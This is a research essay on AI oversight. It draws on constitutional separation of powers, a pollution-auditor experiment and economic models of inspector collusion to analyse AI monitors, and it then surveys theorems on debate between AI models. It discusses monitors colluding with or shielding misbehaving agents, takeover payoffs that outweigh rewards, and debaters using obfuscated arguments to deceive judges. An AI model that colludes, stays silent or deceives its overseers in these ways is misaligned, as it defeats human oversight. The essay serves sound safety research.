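Neither man identified the political party, which later became the main explanation for weak resistance. Within a few years of ratification, Madison was helping Jefferson organise one. The law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued in *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006) that American political conflict soon ran between parties instead of between branches. NYU Law's *Legal Paper Makes Waves* described the view they challenged as an orthodoxy that junior high school students can recite. Theodore Lowi's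 *President v. Congress* (1997) had already examined how the two-party system affected the separation of powers.

Suppose the President spends money that Congress refused to grant, and a House member from the President's party considers leading the resistance. Doing so would damage a leader whose popularity affects her own re-election, because many voters choose by party label. Her party may also withdraw its support from her. If she succeeds, she shares the benefit of a stronger House with 434 other members, including opponents who may soon control it. She probably also supports the purpose of the spending. A member of the other party has electoral and policy reasons to resist, and can attack the President while claiming to defend Congress.

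Levinson and Pildes expect the strength of the check between Congress and the president to depend on which parties control them. Under divided government, when different parties hold the presidency and at least one house of Congress, the branches compete much as Madison hoped. Under unified government, competition can nearly disappear, especially when each party is cohesive and the two are far apart on policy. By NYU Law's account, one party has controlled the government more often than not since 1832. If so, the check has been weak more often than it has been strong.

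*Empire-Building Government in Constitutional Law* (Levinson, 2005) gives a more general reason for doubt. Levinson argued that officials make a government institution's decisions but seldom gain much personally when it gains power. He was objecting to an assumption, common among judges and legal scholars, that government institutions try to expand their power as firms try to expand their profits. Legislators have no personal claim on Congress's power comparable to a shareholder's claim on a firm's profits. They want re-election and the policies they believe in, and they can often get both by giving power away. For example, if they let an agency make an unpopular decision, they can blame the agency.

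These arguments don't refute Madison's principle that an official's interest should be tied to his office. Levinson and Pildes deny that the Constitution achieves this for members of Congress. Separate elections and fixed terms make it safer for a legislator to resist a president, but they don't make her prefer her branch to her party. In a passage that *Separation of Powers Metatheory* quotes, Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule go further, claiming that the separation of powers has "collapsed" because Madison wrongly assumed that ambitious officials would support the power of their own institutions. A developer who expects a model to try to catch misconduct because it has been given the role of monitor would be making the same assumption.

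One remedy Levinson and Pildes discuss is to give the opposition party powers of its own. In Germany, a quarter of the members of the Bundestag can force it to set up a committee of inquiry. Such rules give the power to check the government to people who already have a motive to use it. But that motive is partisan, and an opposition can profit from an unfair accusation as well as a fair one. The Constitutionalist's *Separation of Powers?* (2021) uses the term "situational constitutionalists" for members of Congress who resist a president only when he comes from the other party. It treats their behaviour as a sign that the separation of powers has broken down, even though the parties still check each other.

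### Cases of resistance and rival explanations

Officials have sometimes resisted presidents of their own party or presidents who appointed them:

- In 1937 Franklin Roosevelt asked Congress to let him add up to six justices to the Supreme Court, which had struck down parts of his programme. Democrats held about three quarters of the Senate, but it sent the bill back to committee by 70 votes to 20, which killed it.
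- In 1952 the Court ruled by 6 to 3 in *Youngstown* that Harry Truman could not seize the country's steel mills. Roosevelt or Truman had appointed every one of the justices.
- In 1974 all eight justices who heard *United States v. Nixon* ordered Richard Nixon to hand over his White House tapes. He had appointed three of them.
- In February 2026 the Court held by 6 to 3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that an emergency-powers law did not authorise the tariffs Donald Trump had imposed under it. Two of his own appointees were in the majority.

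Three of these four cases come from the courts, where the Constitution comes closest to meeting Madison's conditions. Federal judges have life tenure and salaries that Congress cannot cut, and Supreme Court justices rarely want another office. Inspectors general, who audit executive departments from within, have much less protection, because the President can remove them. In January 2025 Trump dismissed more than a dozen without giving Congress the thirty days' notice required by law. His party controlled both houses, and Congress did not reverse the dismissals.

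Some scholars doubt that party loyalty is what weakens Congress. Joseph Postell (2018), in *The Rise and Fall of Political Parties in America*, argues that parties strengthen the legislature and help it to check the executive. This is plausible, since several hundred members would struggle to act together without parties to organise them. Patricia Wald (2007), a former chief judge of the federal appeals court in Washington, and her co-author say Congress has let its procedures deteriorate until it lacks the cohesion to stand up to an overbearing executive, even when it wants to. Better procedures would help with that problem, but they might do nothing if members lack the motive to resist, as Levinson and Pildes think they often do.

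In *Intraparty Conflict and the Separation of Powers* (2023), Gregory Elinson argues that scholars have paid too much attention to conflict between the parties and too little to conflict within them. In a draft of the article, Elinson observes that even Congresses facing a president of the other party have not mounted a sustained defence of their powers. This counts against Madison and also against Levinson and Pildes, whose theory predicts resistance under divided government. Roosevelt's defeat in 1937 fits Elinson's view better, since Roosevelt could not have lost so heavily unless many Democrats had opposed him.

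Researchers have also tried to measure resistance by counting investigations, with conflicting results. David Mayhew, in *Divided We Govern* (1991), found that prominent investigations of the executive were about as common under unified as under divided government. David Parker and Matthew Dull, in *Divided We Quarrel* (2009), counted committee investigations of alleged wrongdoing in the executive from 1947 to 2004. They found more investigations, and more intensive ones, under divided government, though the pattern varied with the period and the state of the parties.

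Even if Congress consistently resisted presidents less under unified government, the cause would be uncertain. The elections that produce unified government often also produce a Congress that agrees with the President, so its members may stay quiet because they see nothing to resist. A president who expects resistance may drop a plan before anyone outside the White House hears of it, so an effective check can leave no record. There have also been too few presidents to separate the effect of party from the effects of everything else that changed with them.

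The historical record contains clear cases of officials who did not defend their offices, so holding an office does not reliably make a person defend it. The record cannot show how often members of Congress would have resisted under different incentives. Finding that out would require changing the incentives of some people who serve as checks and leaving those of similar people unchanged.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

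*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studies pollution auditors in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each plant chose its own auditor and paid the fee. The High Court, which created the scheme, had added safeguards, such as barring an audit firm from serving a plant for more than three years in a row and letting the regulator withdraw the licence of an auditor who filed false reports.

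Everyone involved agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants said they paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but the researchers estimated that an honest audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, would cost about 40,000. Evidently some auditors were not taking all the readings they reported. Like the state constitutions that Madison criticised, the scheme had sensible written rules, but the people who could apply them had little reason to do so.

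The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, in 2009 and 2010. Duflo and colleagues, working with the state regulator, chose about half the plants at random for a new system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool, initially 45,000 rupees, whatever the report contained.
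- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. These visits were called back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

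Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the old system, where auditors had no warning that this might happen. The researchers could then compare auditors' reports with another team's measurements under both systems.

| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
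| Back-check particulate readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | about 29% | about 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported suspiciously many plants as just below the legal limit. They reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, while the back-checks found that 59% exceeded it. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80% across all pollutants, but a cluster of readings just below the limit remained, which shows that some false reporting continued.

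Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, fifteen of them in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal at a plant under the new system, which makes it unlikely that the new system merely attracted more honest auditors. When Duflo and colleagues compared these firms' reports with the back-checks, the estimated effect was in the same direction but too imprecise to rule out chance. The results support Madison's general approach, because the auditors became more truthful when their incentives changed, without anyone having to find better auditors.

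Plants also responded to the new system by polluting less. A survey about six months after the last audits found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at plants under the old system, where a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution. A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14, though the researchers give reasons to think those readings were genuine. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

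The reductions came from the worst polluters, probably because those plants expected an accurate report to lead to punishment. When its own inspectors found a reading more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened to close the plant or cut off its power in over 70% of cases. For readings less than one and a half times the limit, it did so in under 10%.

Each year, between a quarter and a third of the plants in the sample filed no audit report, for reasons ranging from closure to disputes over whether the rules applied to them. The pollution data suggest that, under the old system, these included especially dirty plants. The new system made auditors more honest but gave them no power over plants that did not submit to an audit.

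The experiment cannot show which of the changes did the work. Madison's condition on pay was only one of them. Random assignment also took the choice of auditor away from the plant, which resembles his rule on appointments, and the back-checks and bonus added supervision and a reward for accuracy. There were too few plants to test each part separately. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depended on one another:

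- If a central pool paid the auditors but plants could still choose them, plants would look for lenient ones.
- If auditors earned more but nobody repeated their readings, they could keep the extra money and go on inventing results.
- If there were back-checks but plants still did the hiring, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business.

Reported pollution under the new system had been falling during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus for accuracy began. No similar jump occurred under the old system. This suggests that the bonus itself helped, but every auditor under the new system became eligible at the same time, so some other change at the start of the year could have contributed.

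The Gujarat experiment is good evidence for a package that includes independent pay, but much weaker evidence for independent pay alone. Independence removes an auditor's reason to please the plant, but an independent auditor may still prefer to skip the inspection. Madison relied on ambition to make officials use their independence, and in Gujarat the back-checks and the bonus had to do this.

A second team could check the auditors' reports by taking a sample from the same pipe. A developer who wanted to reward a monitor for accuracy would need an equally dependable way to verify some of its reports. A report that a program fails a test is fairly easy to verify, but a report that another model intended to deceive someone is much harder.

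The scheme also depended on the honesty of the back-checkers. The colleges that did the back-checks never audited these plants for a fee, so they had no customers among them to protect. But the experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the results might be weaker over a longer period if the back-checkers began to collude with the auditors.

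## Formal models of a monitor that might collude

Economists were studying collusion between inspectors and the people they inspect long before the Gujarat experiment raised the worry about its back-checkers. They start from principal-agent theory, in which one party, the principal, delegates work to another, the agent, who knows more about the work and wants something different from it. The agent is usually a person, such as an employee or a borrower. The principal can hire somebody to watch the agent, but the watcher also has interests and may gain more by keeping quiet than by reporting the agent.

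Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) applies the theory to AI. In his example, a user tells an AI agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months from a $100,000 investment. The user does not say which methods are off limits, whether the agent must report back, or whether it may delegate part of the job to other agents. The user also cannot easily watch what the agent does. A user who assigns a second AI model to watch the first has delegated twice, and most of these questions also apply to the monitor.

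### Outbidding the bribe

Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, a working paper published in a journal the following year, added a supervisor to the usual model of an owner and a worker. The worker's output depends on his effort and on something the owner cannot see, such as the quality of his machine. The owner sets a lower target for bad machines, with pay that just covers the effort of meeting it. A worker with a good machine can pass it off as a bad one, meet the lower target with less effort, and be paid for effort he did not make.

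The supervisor sometimes finds proof of which machine it is and sometimes finds nothing. He can hide proof but cannot forge it, and he cares only about his own income. He and the worker can make a side deal that both will honour.

If the supervisor finds proof that the machine is good, the worker will pay him up to the full value of the easier day to claim that he found nothing. The owner therefore has to pay the supervisor at least that much for the proof. The owner can also make the bribe smaller by asking for less output from bad machines and paying less for it, because a cheating worker then saves less effort. But honest workers with bad machines then produce less than they should, which is a loss to the owner.

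In Tirole's solution, nobody pays a bribe. The owner can openly offer the supervisor and the worker any bargain they could make in private, so the owner does no worse by setting pay that gives them no reason to collude. The threat of collusion still leaves the owner worse off than if collusion were impossible, because the owner has to pay the supervisor more and set lower targets for the worker. So a developer who never catches its monitors colluding cannot conclude that the possibility of collusion is harmless.

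The supervisor needs no special reward for proof that a machine is bad, because the worker wants the owner to see it. Unless the owner pays enough for proof that the machine is good, the supervisor becomes the worker's advocate. He reports all the evidence that excuses the worker and withholds the evidence against the worker, but never reports anything false.

Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, extended Tirole's model to include a worker who pays the supervisor in advance not to monitor him. They found that the owner can ignore this kind of collusion if monitoring is likely to produce information cheaply, presumably because the reward for proof then makes monitoring worthwhile for the supervisor anyway.

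Tirole's result depends on the supervisor being able to prove what he reports. In *A theory of supervision with endogenous transaction costs*, Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort consider a supervisor who has only an opinion about the worker's productivity and cannot prove it. If he cared only about his average income, the principal could let him keep the profits and bear the losses, and a false report would then hurt only him. But a supervisor who dislikes risk wants some protection from losses, and the more protection he has, the less he loses by reporting falsely.

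### Borrowers who vouch for one another

Varian (1989), in *Monitoring Agents with Other Agents*, considers people who do the same kind of work and watch each other. His example is the Grameen Bank in Bangladesh, which lent small sums to villagers in groups of about five. Two members could borrow first, then two more, then the fifth, and each later loan depended on the earlier borrowers' repayments. Varian reports that the bank recovered 98% of its loans, while conventional lenders in Bangladesh recovered 30 to 40%. Mutual monitoring may explain much of the gap, but members also helped each other with payments, and the bank aimed to develop the countryside rather than make a profit.

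In his formal version, a good borrower can turn a loan of 1 into V > 1, and a bad borrower produces nothing. Borrowers know which of their neighbours are good. The bank can find out only by paying for an interview, so it interviews one member of each group at random. It lends to the whole group if that member is good and to nobody otherwise.

Now suppose that a group of *n* good borrowers is deciding whether to admit a bad one. He has no project to spend the money on, so he can offer to share out his loan, which gives each of them 1/*n*. If they refuse, each makes V − 1. If they accept, the bank interviews him with probability 1/(*n* + 1), and then nobody gets anything. Otherwise each makes V − 1 plus the bribe. Refusing him pays only if

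*n*/(*n* + 1) × (V − 1 + 1/*n*) < V − 1,

which simplifies to V > 2. An honest project has to double the borrower's money before the group will turn the bribe down. Making the group larger doesn't help, because each member's bribe gets smaller but so does the chance that the bank picks the bad borrower.

Lending in sequence, as Grameen did, makes honesty much easier to sustain. Each member gets a loan only if those ahead of her succeed, and the bad borrower has an even chance of being ahead of her. If he is, she gets the bribe but no loan. The condition becomes V − 1 > 2/(*n* + 2). With four good members, V need only exceed about 1.33. As the group grows, this threshold falls towards 1, because the bribe shrinks while the chance of being behind the bad borrower stays at one half. The good members keep him out because they could lose their loans if he fails. A developer could give an AI monitor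 a similar motive by making its later rewards depend on how the work it approved turns out.

Varian also concludes that a principal should prefer a monitor who makes good conduct a dollar cheaper for the agent to one who makes misconduct a dollar more expensive. Both widen the difference in cost between the two by a dollar, but the first also makes the job more attractive, so the principal can pay less to fill it.

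People close enough to monitor each other can also protect each other. Varian shows that if agents insure one another against the same results that the principal uses to set their pay, the principal is worse off, because the insurance weakens the incentives. Mutual insurance helps the principal only when it covers misfortunes that the principal cannot observe.

Wernerfelt (1990), in a comment also titled *Monitoring Agents With Other Agents*, objects that this kind of theory favours groups from the start, because a principal with several agents can always ignore what they know about each other and so, in theory, never does worse than with one. He thinks it is fairer to compare groups with what a market would supply, such as credit bureaus, which he expects to improve faster than group schemes as the number of borrowers grows. The same objection applies to AI monitors. Adding a second model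 should be compared with alternatives such as paying human inspectors or giving the first model fewer permissions, as well as with doing nothing.

### Two bodies that have to agree

*Separation of Powers and Political Accountability* (Persson, Roland and Tabellini, 1997) formally models Madison's own case, with voters, an executive and a legislature as the players. Politicians want to divert public money to themselves and to stay in office. No constitution can specify the right decision for every occasion, so voters discipline politicians mainly by dismissing them afterwards.

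Voters can only weakly restrain a single ruler by threatening to remove him. He can take as much as possible now and lose office, or take less and keep it. The voters have to let him take something, because otherwise he would have no reason to hold back.

Persson, Roland and Tabellini warn in *Separation of Powers and Accountability*, an earlier version of the work, that separating powers can leave voters worse off. If two bodies can each draw on the treasury without the other's consent, neither gains much from restraint, since the other may take whatever it leaves. Economists call this a common-pool problem.

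Separation helps the voters only if the bodies have conflicting interests and both must agree on policy. For example, one body might set the level of taxes and the other decide how to spend the money. The first body gains little by raising taxes for politicians to pocket, because the second would control the proceeds. The first does better to keep taxes down and be re-elected. The second might like to take more, but it can spend only what the first agrees to raise. The voters benefit because the body with less to gain from the abuse can stop it. Persson and colleagues add that the arrangement can reveal information that politicians have and voters lack.

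The two bodies must have conflicting interests, and each must need the other's consent. If their interests conflict but neither needs the other's consent, the common-pool problem returns. If both must agree but their interests coincide, they can share the proceeds. Under unified party government, as Levinson and Pildes describe it, both bodies must still agree, but much of the conflict is gone. A developer who requires two models to approve every action has met only the consent condition, which is the easier one to meet.

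*Why Do Voters Dismantle Checks and Balances?* (Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik, 2013) argues that checks can backfire by making a president cheaper to bribe. It assumes that each extra dollar matters less to a politician who already has many. A rich minority would therefore have to pay a great deal to change the policies of an unchecked president, who can take public money for himself, but less if the legislature prevents him from taking it. Where such bribery is likely, poor voters may prefer an unchecked president who takes money for himself but also redistributes to them.

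Acemoglu and colleagues point to Venezuela, Ecuador and Bolivia, where between 61% and 72% of voters approved constitutions that strengthened the president. These cases fit the theory's concern with elite control, though they admit that the presidents never said in their speeches that checks make a president cheaper to bribe. That idea matters for designs such as AgentCity, whose clerks cannot hold stakes. A checker with nothing of its own may be impartial, but a small bribe will be enough to sway it if it wants anything that somebody else can supply.

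### A simplified illustration

This simplified example uses invented numbers. An AI agent has misbehaved, and a monitor has found out. The monitor can report the misbehavior or stay silent.

- The agent gains G if nobody reports it.
- The monitor earns R for a true report.
- The monitor values the agent's gain at a weight of *s*. If *s* = 0 it does not care what the agent gets, and if *s* = 1 it cares as much as the agent does.
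- The agent can pay the monitor with efficiency *k*. If *k* = 0.3, then 30% of what the agent gives up reaches the monitor as something it values.
- Silence exposes the monitor to a penalty F with probability *p*.

If the agent gives up an amount *t* as a bribe, the monitor's benefit from silence is *kt* + *s*(G − *t*). This is a straight line in *t*, so the best offer is at one end: the agent pays over everything, which is worth *k*G to the monitor, or pays nothing, which is worth *s*G. After subtracting the expected penalty, reporting pays when

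R + *p*F > G × (the larger of *k* and *s*).

Let G = 100, *k* = 0.3, *p* = 0.1 and F = 50. The expected penalty is 5. A monitor with *s* = 0 compares a bribe worth 30 with R + 5, so it reports if R exceeds 25. A monitor with *s* = 1 needs no bribe and reports only if R exceeds 95. The table shows how some changes affect these figures.

| Change to the example | Reward needed if *s* = 0 | Reward needed if *s* = 1 |
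|---|---|---|
| None | more than 25 | more than 95 |
| Silence brings the penalty half the time (*p* = 0.5) | more than 5 | more than 75 |
| The agent has no way to pay (*k* = 0) | none | more than 95 |
| A second monitor of the same kind also knows, and will stay silent if it gains by doing so | more than 10 | more than 95 |

Raising *p* has the same effect as the surprise back-checks on auditors in Gujarat, and it helps with both monitors. Blocking payments stops collusion by the monitor that only wants a bribe, but it has no effect on the one that shares the agent's goal. A developer also can't simply choose *k*. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues find that the cost of striking a side deal depends on how much is at stake, how accurate the supervision is, and how much the supervisor dislikes risk.

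The developer could also raise R, but a larger reward strengthens the incentive to make false accusations. Suppose the monitor earns R if the judge believes an invented report and loses 50 if the judge does not. With R at 25, the monitor gains on average from inventing a report only if the judge would believe it more than two thirds of the time. With R at 95, that threshold falls to a little over a third. So a developer who uses a large reward to keep a monitor with *s* = 1 honest needs a considerably better judge.

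No fixed R is enough if G is control over everything the reward could buy. The developer has to pay R out of what it owns, and a successful takeover would give the agent all of that, including the money set aside for R. For a monitor with *s* = 1, R is then part of G and cannot exceed it. The penalty doesn't help either, since nobody would be left to impose it after a successful takeover. This is the problem of the children's treasure chest in the "city of sociopaths" objection. As long as *k* is above zero, even a monitor that cares only about bribes will eventually take one if G keeps growing and R stays the same.

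But a takeover can fail. If the prize is worth 10,000 and the plan would work once in a thousand attempts, the plan is worth only 10 on average to a risk-neutral monitor, which would prefer any reward above 10. Additional checkers matter mostly because they reduce the takeover's chance of success.

Adding a second monitor has a different effect depending on *s*. With *s* = 0, the agent must bribe both monitors out of the same 100, so each receives something worth 15 instead of 30. With *s* = 1, the monitors share the agent's goal, so both get the outcome they want without dividing anything. If each is certain that the other will stay silent, the second monitor adds nothing.

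A monitor needs less reward to report if it is uncertain about the other monitor's goals. Suppose that a monitor with *s* = 1 thinks there is an even chance that the second monitor will report, and that it will itself receive the full penalty of 50 if that happens. Silence is worth 95 if the other is silent too and −50 if it isn't, an average of 22.5. The reward needed therefore falls from 95 to 22.5, although the monitor's own goal has not changed. If ten other monitors each had an independent even chance of reporting, the agent would escape only about once in a thousand times. Drexler's advice to make a plot fail unless everyone joins it relies on this arithmetic.

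Independence matters because copies of one model can predict each other, so ten copies may provide little more uncertainty than one. In a term paper that builds on Tirole, Xiong finds that adding a second supervisor beside the first always saves the principal money when pay is set to prevent collusion, but that adding levels above the supervisor's own supervisor is never efficient. A term paper is weak authority, and the first result should not reassure anyone who uses the same model for both supervisors.

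### What carries over to AI models

Kolt doubts that incentive design, monitoring and enforcement, the usual remedies for agency problems, will work on AI agents. These remedies correspond roughly to R, *p* and F in the illustration. His reasons are that nobody can interpret how these agents reach their decisions and that they work at unprecedented speed and scale. An agent may finish thousands of steps before a person reads the first report about it, which lowers the chance of catching a silent monitor in time. An AI monitor can keep up with that speed, but its own decisions are just as hard to interpret. Kolt relies on legal and economic reasoning rather than tests of AI agents, so his argument gives a reason to check whether the remedies work but doesn't show that they fail.

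The most doubtful assumption is that a monitor responds to incentives offered after its training. An official can change his behaviour as soon as he hears of a new reward. A model's weights usually stay fixed once training ends, even if the developer later writes in the monitor's instructions that each true report will earn a reward. That promise affects the monitor only if training gave it an aim that the reward would serve, or a habit of acting as if it had one.

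R can therefore be either a score in training or an offer to a finished model. If it is a score, the inequality describes roughly which behaviour the training will strengthen. If silence scores better on average because the trainers seldom catch it, training will tend to teach silence. If R is an offer, the inequality predicts what the monitor will do only if the monitor compares payoffs as the theory assumes. Training also cannot cover the largest stakes, because no developer can put real control of its company into a practice exercise.

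The error could go in either direction. A monitor with a strong habit of reporting might report even when a calculating official would take the bribe. A monitor might also keep quiet without a bribe, as some AI agents did when they helped their peers for nothing. A high *s* could explain their behavior, but so could a habit of being helpful.

Varian also assumes that the agent can turn down the job, so the principal has to make it attractive. For this reason, the principal prefers making good conduct cheaper for the agent to making misconduct more expensive. An AI model cannot turn down the job, so making good conduct a dollar cheaper is worth exactly as much to the developer as making misconduct a dollar more expensive.

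Economists usually assume that the principal will keep its promises. A model can't sue over a broken promise the way an employee can sue for unpaid wages, so if it weighed offers at all, it might reasonably discount them. Varian describes a case where the principal would be tempted to cheat. An able agent can teach a less able one, so if output stays low, the principal can infer that the other agent isn't able either. The principal would then want to change the terms, but if agents expected this, an able one would do better not to teach and to pass for less able. Similarly, if monitors cared about the consequences, a developer that used their candid reports against them would give them a reason to be less candid.

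Tirole's assumption about proof holds for AI monitors when the evidence is a log or a failed test that the developer stores out of the monitor's reach, but not when it is the monitor's opinion about another model's intentions. His assumption about side deals probably exaggerates the danger of bribery, since a monitor with no memory and no property is hard to bribe. But his supervisor has *s* = 0 and would never protect the worker without a bribe, whereas among AI models that share weights or training, a common aim is probably a bigger threat than bribery.

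A developer can test directly whether a monitor will collude by presenting it with the same invented temptation many times and varying the reward, the bribe and the identity of the other model. The results will be misleading if the monitor can tell that the temptation is invented.

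## Formal results on debate between two models

A developer who relies on a monitor has to reward it enough to outweigh whatever it could gain by staying silent. In debate, the rules themselves give the two models opposed motives, because the game is zero-sum, meaning that only one model can win and each gains exactly what the other loses. Of the proposals for having AI models check one another, debate comes closest to creating Madison's rivalry by design, and computer scientists have proved theorems about when it works.

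Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the basic version in *AI safety via debate*. Both models see a question and state their answers. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human then decides which gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards the winner. Both models may give the same answer and compete to support it better, so neither has to defend a falsehood.

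The debate proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say only experiments can settle whether this holds in a particular setting. They also considered a game that would reward both models whenever both were honest, but nobody has an independent measure of honesty, and two models that shared a reward could agree on a consistent set of lies.

### How a judge can check 1,000 numbers by looking at one

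Suppose a charity received 1,000 donations totaling $50,000, and a model reports a total of $50,090 because it counted one $10 gift as $100. Call this model the claimant and its opponent the challenger. The judge has no time to add up 1,000 numbers, so the claimant must split the list in two and give a subtotal for each half. If the subtotals don't add up to $50,090, the judge can see that at once. If they do, at least one of them is false, and the challenger, which has added up the list, points to a false one. The claimant then has to split that half in the same way, and the dispute shrinks from 1,000 donations to 500, 250, 125 and so on, until only one remains after ten rounds. The judge looks it up, finds $10 where the claimant said $100, and declares the challenger the winner.

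The judge has done ten additions and looked up one number. A million donations would take only about twenty rounds. An honest claimant can survive any challenge, because every challenge ends at a donation that it reported correctly. Irving and colleagues describe the same procedure for counting the prime numbers below some limit. The procedure works only if the judge can see the last piece of evidence directly. As they point out, two models can't usefully debate how a coin landed if nobody shows the coin.

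Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them, to show how far this idea could go. They replaced the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Such a program can solve some problems unaided and check proposed solutions to many more, just as someone who can't solve a sudoku can check a finished one.

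This judge can decide every question in PSPACE if the two debaters play perfectly. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer could settle with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needed exponentially many steps. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves. Nobody could examine every line of play, but a novice can watch two perfect players finish a single game and count the score.

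The theorem assumes that both models play perfectly, which may require an exponential amount of computing. It also assumes that the judge applies the rules without error, but people tend to accept arguments for things they already believe. Irving and colleagues therefore call the result an analogy and leave it to experiments to show how real models and judges perform.

The debaters also need to be about equally strong, since a much stronger one might tell lies that its opponent couldn't refute. The simplest remedy is to give both the same weights. Irving and colleagues suggest also letting each debater read the other's internal calculations, so that they become in effect one agent competing against itself. This is nearly the opposite of Drexler's advice to use dissimilar systems with few channels between them. Identical weights bring back the risks of correlated error and collusion between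 copies.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

The challenger in the charity example could add up the list. Suppose instead it has seen only the bank balance. It knows the total is wrong but not which entry is wrong, so in every round it has to guess which half to dispute. It needs to guess right ten times in a row, which will happen in about one debate in a thousand.

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described the obfuscated-arguments problem: a dishonest debater could often deliberately construct an argument so long and complicated that the honest debater couldn't locate the fatal error in it. Their debaters and judges were people, and many of the questions were about physics.

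Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that mathematicians can prove has smaller factors, though nobody has found them. The dishonest debater picks a number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but would have to factor RSA-2048 to say which. The dishonest debater can likewise insist that some step in the honest debater's proof is wrong without saying which. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular trick would succeed, because the honest debater could probably explain to the judge why factoring is so much harder than checking the proof.

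They found the physics arguments harder to tell apart. To build an obfuscated argument, a debater starts with the answer it has to defend. It picks a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. It argues for that claim and repeats the process until it is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support a false conclusion easily.

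Honest arguments can look much like flawed ones. If a conclusion needs 100 independent steps and each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that every step is right is only about 37%. So a challenger who says that every step is slightly doubtful has raised a serious objection, even if the argument contains no flaw.

In Madison's terms, the challenger has the motive to expose the lie but lacks the means. It can read the whole argument but can't work out where the lie is. The PSPACE theorem avoids this problem because it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, which could always find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge of realistic debaters can trust an argument only when a random search would probably find a flaw if one existed. The argument must therefore be fairly small, or robust enough to stay correct unless it contains many errors. Later theorists have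 tried both approaches.

### Arguments written out in full

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a debate in which the claimant must write out all its reasoning in steps that a person could check. The challenger may stop the debate at any step it thinks is wrong, and the judge rules on that step alone. Since both models can check every step, the honest one needs only polynomial effort to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the reasoning is. If a model drafted a legal contract, for example, a person would read a few sentences of it, whether it ran to ten pages or a thousand.

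Brown-Cohen and colleagues also allow for people giving different answers to the same question. At each step, the claimant states the probability that a person would say yes, and the judge tests a disputed probability by asking the question repeatedly. This version works only if small errors in the probabilities have little effect on the final result.

The main drawback is how much the model has to write. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a model may have a short argument that AI systems can judge, while the version that humans can judge is far too long for the model to produce. For a large computer program, the model would have to document why every piece of code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

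### Arguments that survive a few errors

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to splitting a claim into parts but no longer asks the challenger to find the false part. The claimant, now called the prover, splits the claim, and the challenger, now called the estimator, assigns a probability to each part. The prover then picks a part whose probability it thinks is wrong, says whether that probability is too high or too low, and must split the part in turn. The prover is rewarded if the estimator's next probabilities are inconsistent with its previous ones in the direction the prover predicted. In the final round, a human judgement replaces the estimator's probabilities.

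Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten parts, one of which is false, and neither model can identify the false one. The estimator gives each part a 10% chance of being false. The part the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate was off by only ten percentage points and the prover gets little reward. Obfuscation no longer helps because the prover must locate the error to get a larger reward.

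A dishonest estimator could try to defeat a true argument by casting slight doubt on every part of it. To prevent this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part's answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. If the conclusion depends on all 100 steps being correct, ρ is 100. If it needs support from only a majority of studies and two thirds support it, ρ is 4.

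An honest prover can get a positive score against any estimator if its argument is stable and it can answer the argument's parts correctly. An estimator with comparable computing power can keep a dishonest prover's average score low, even when the argument is unstable. The estimator's work grows exponentially with the number of parts in each split, so each split must have few parts. True but unstable arguments lose, which makes the procedure less useful but not less safe.

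This guarantee holds on average over many questions, so the result on any particular question may be wrong. The guarantee also assumes that the prover settles on a strategy first and that the estimator then finds a good reply to it. A version dated July 2026 repairs the theorem by correcting an earlier preprint's definition of stability.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proved a stronger result for the same class of arguments, with simpler rules. The claimant splits its claim into parts and says which are true. The challenger calculates how much the conclusion depends on a few of the parts. If the conclusion depends on them too heavily, the claimant loses. Otherwise the challenger picks a part at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues on that part.

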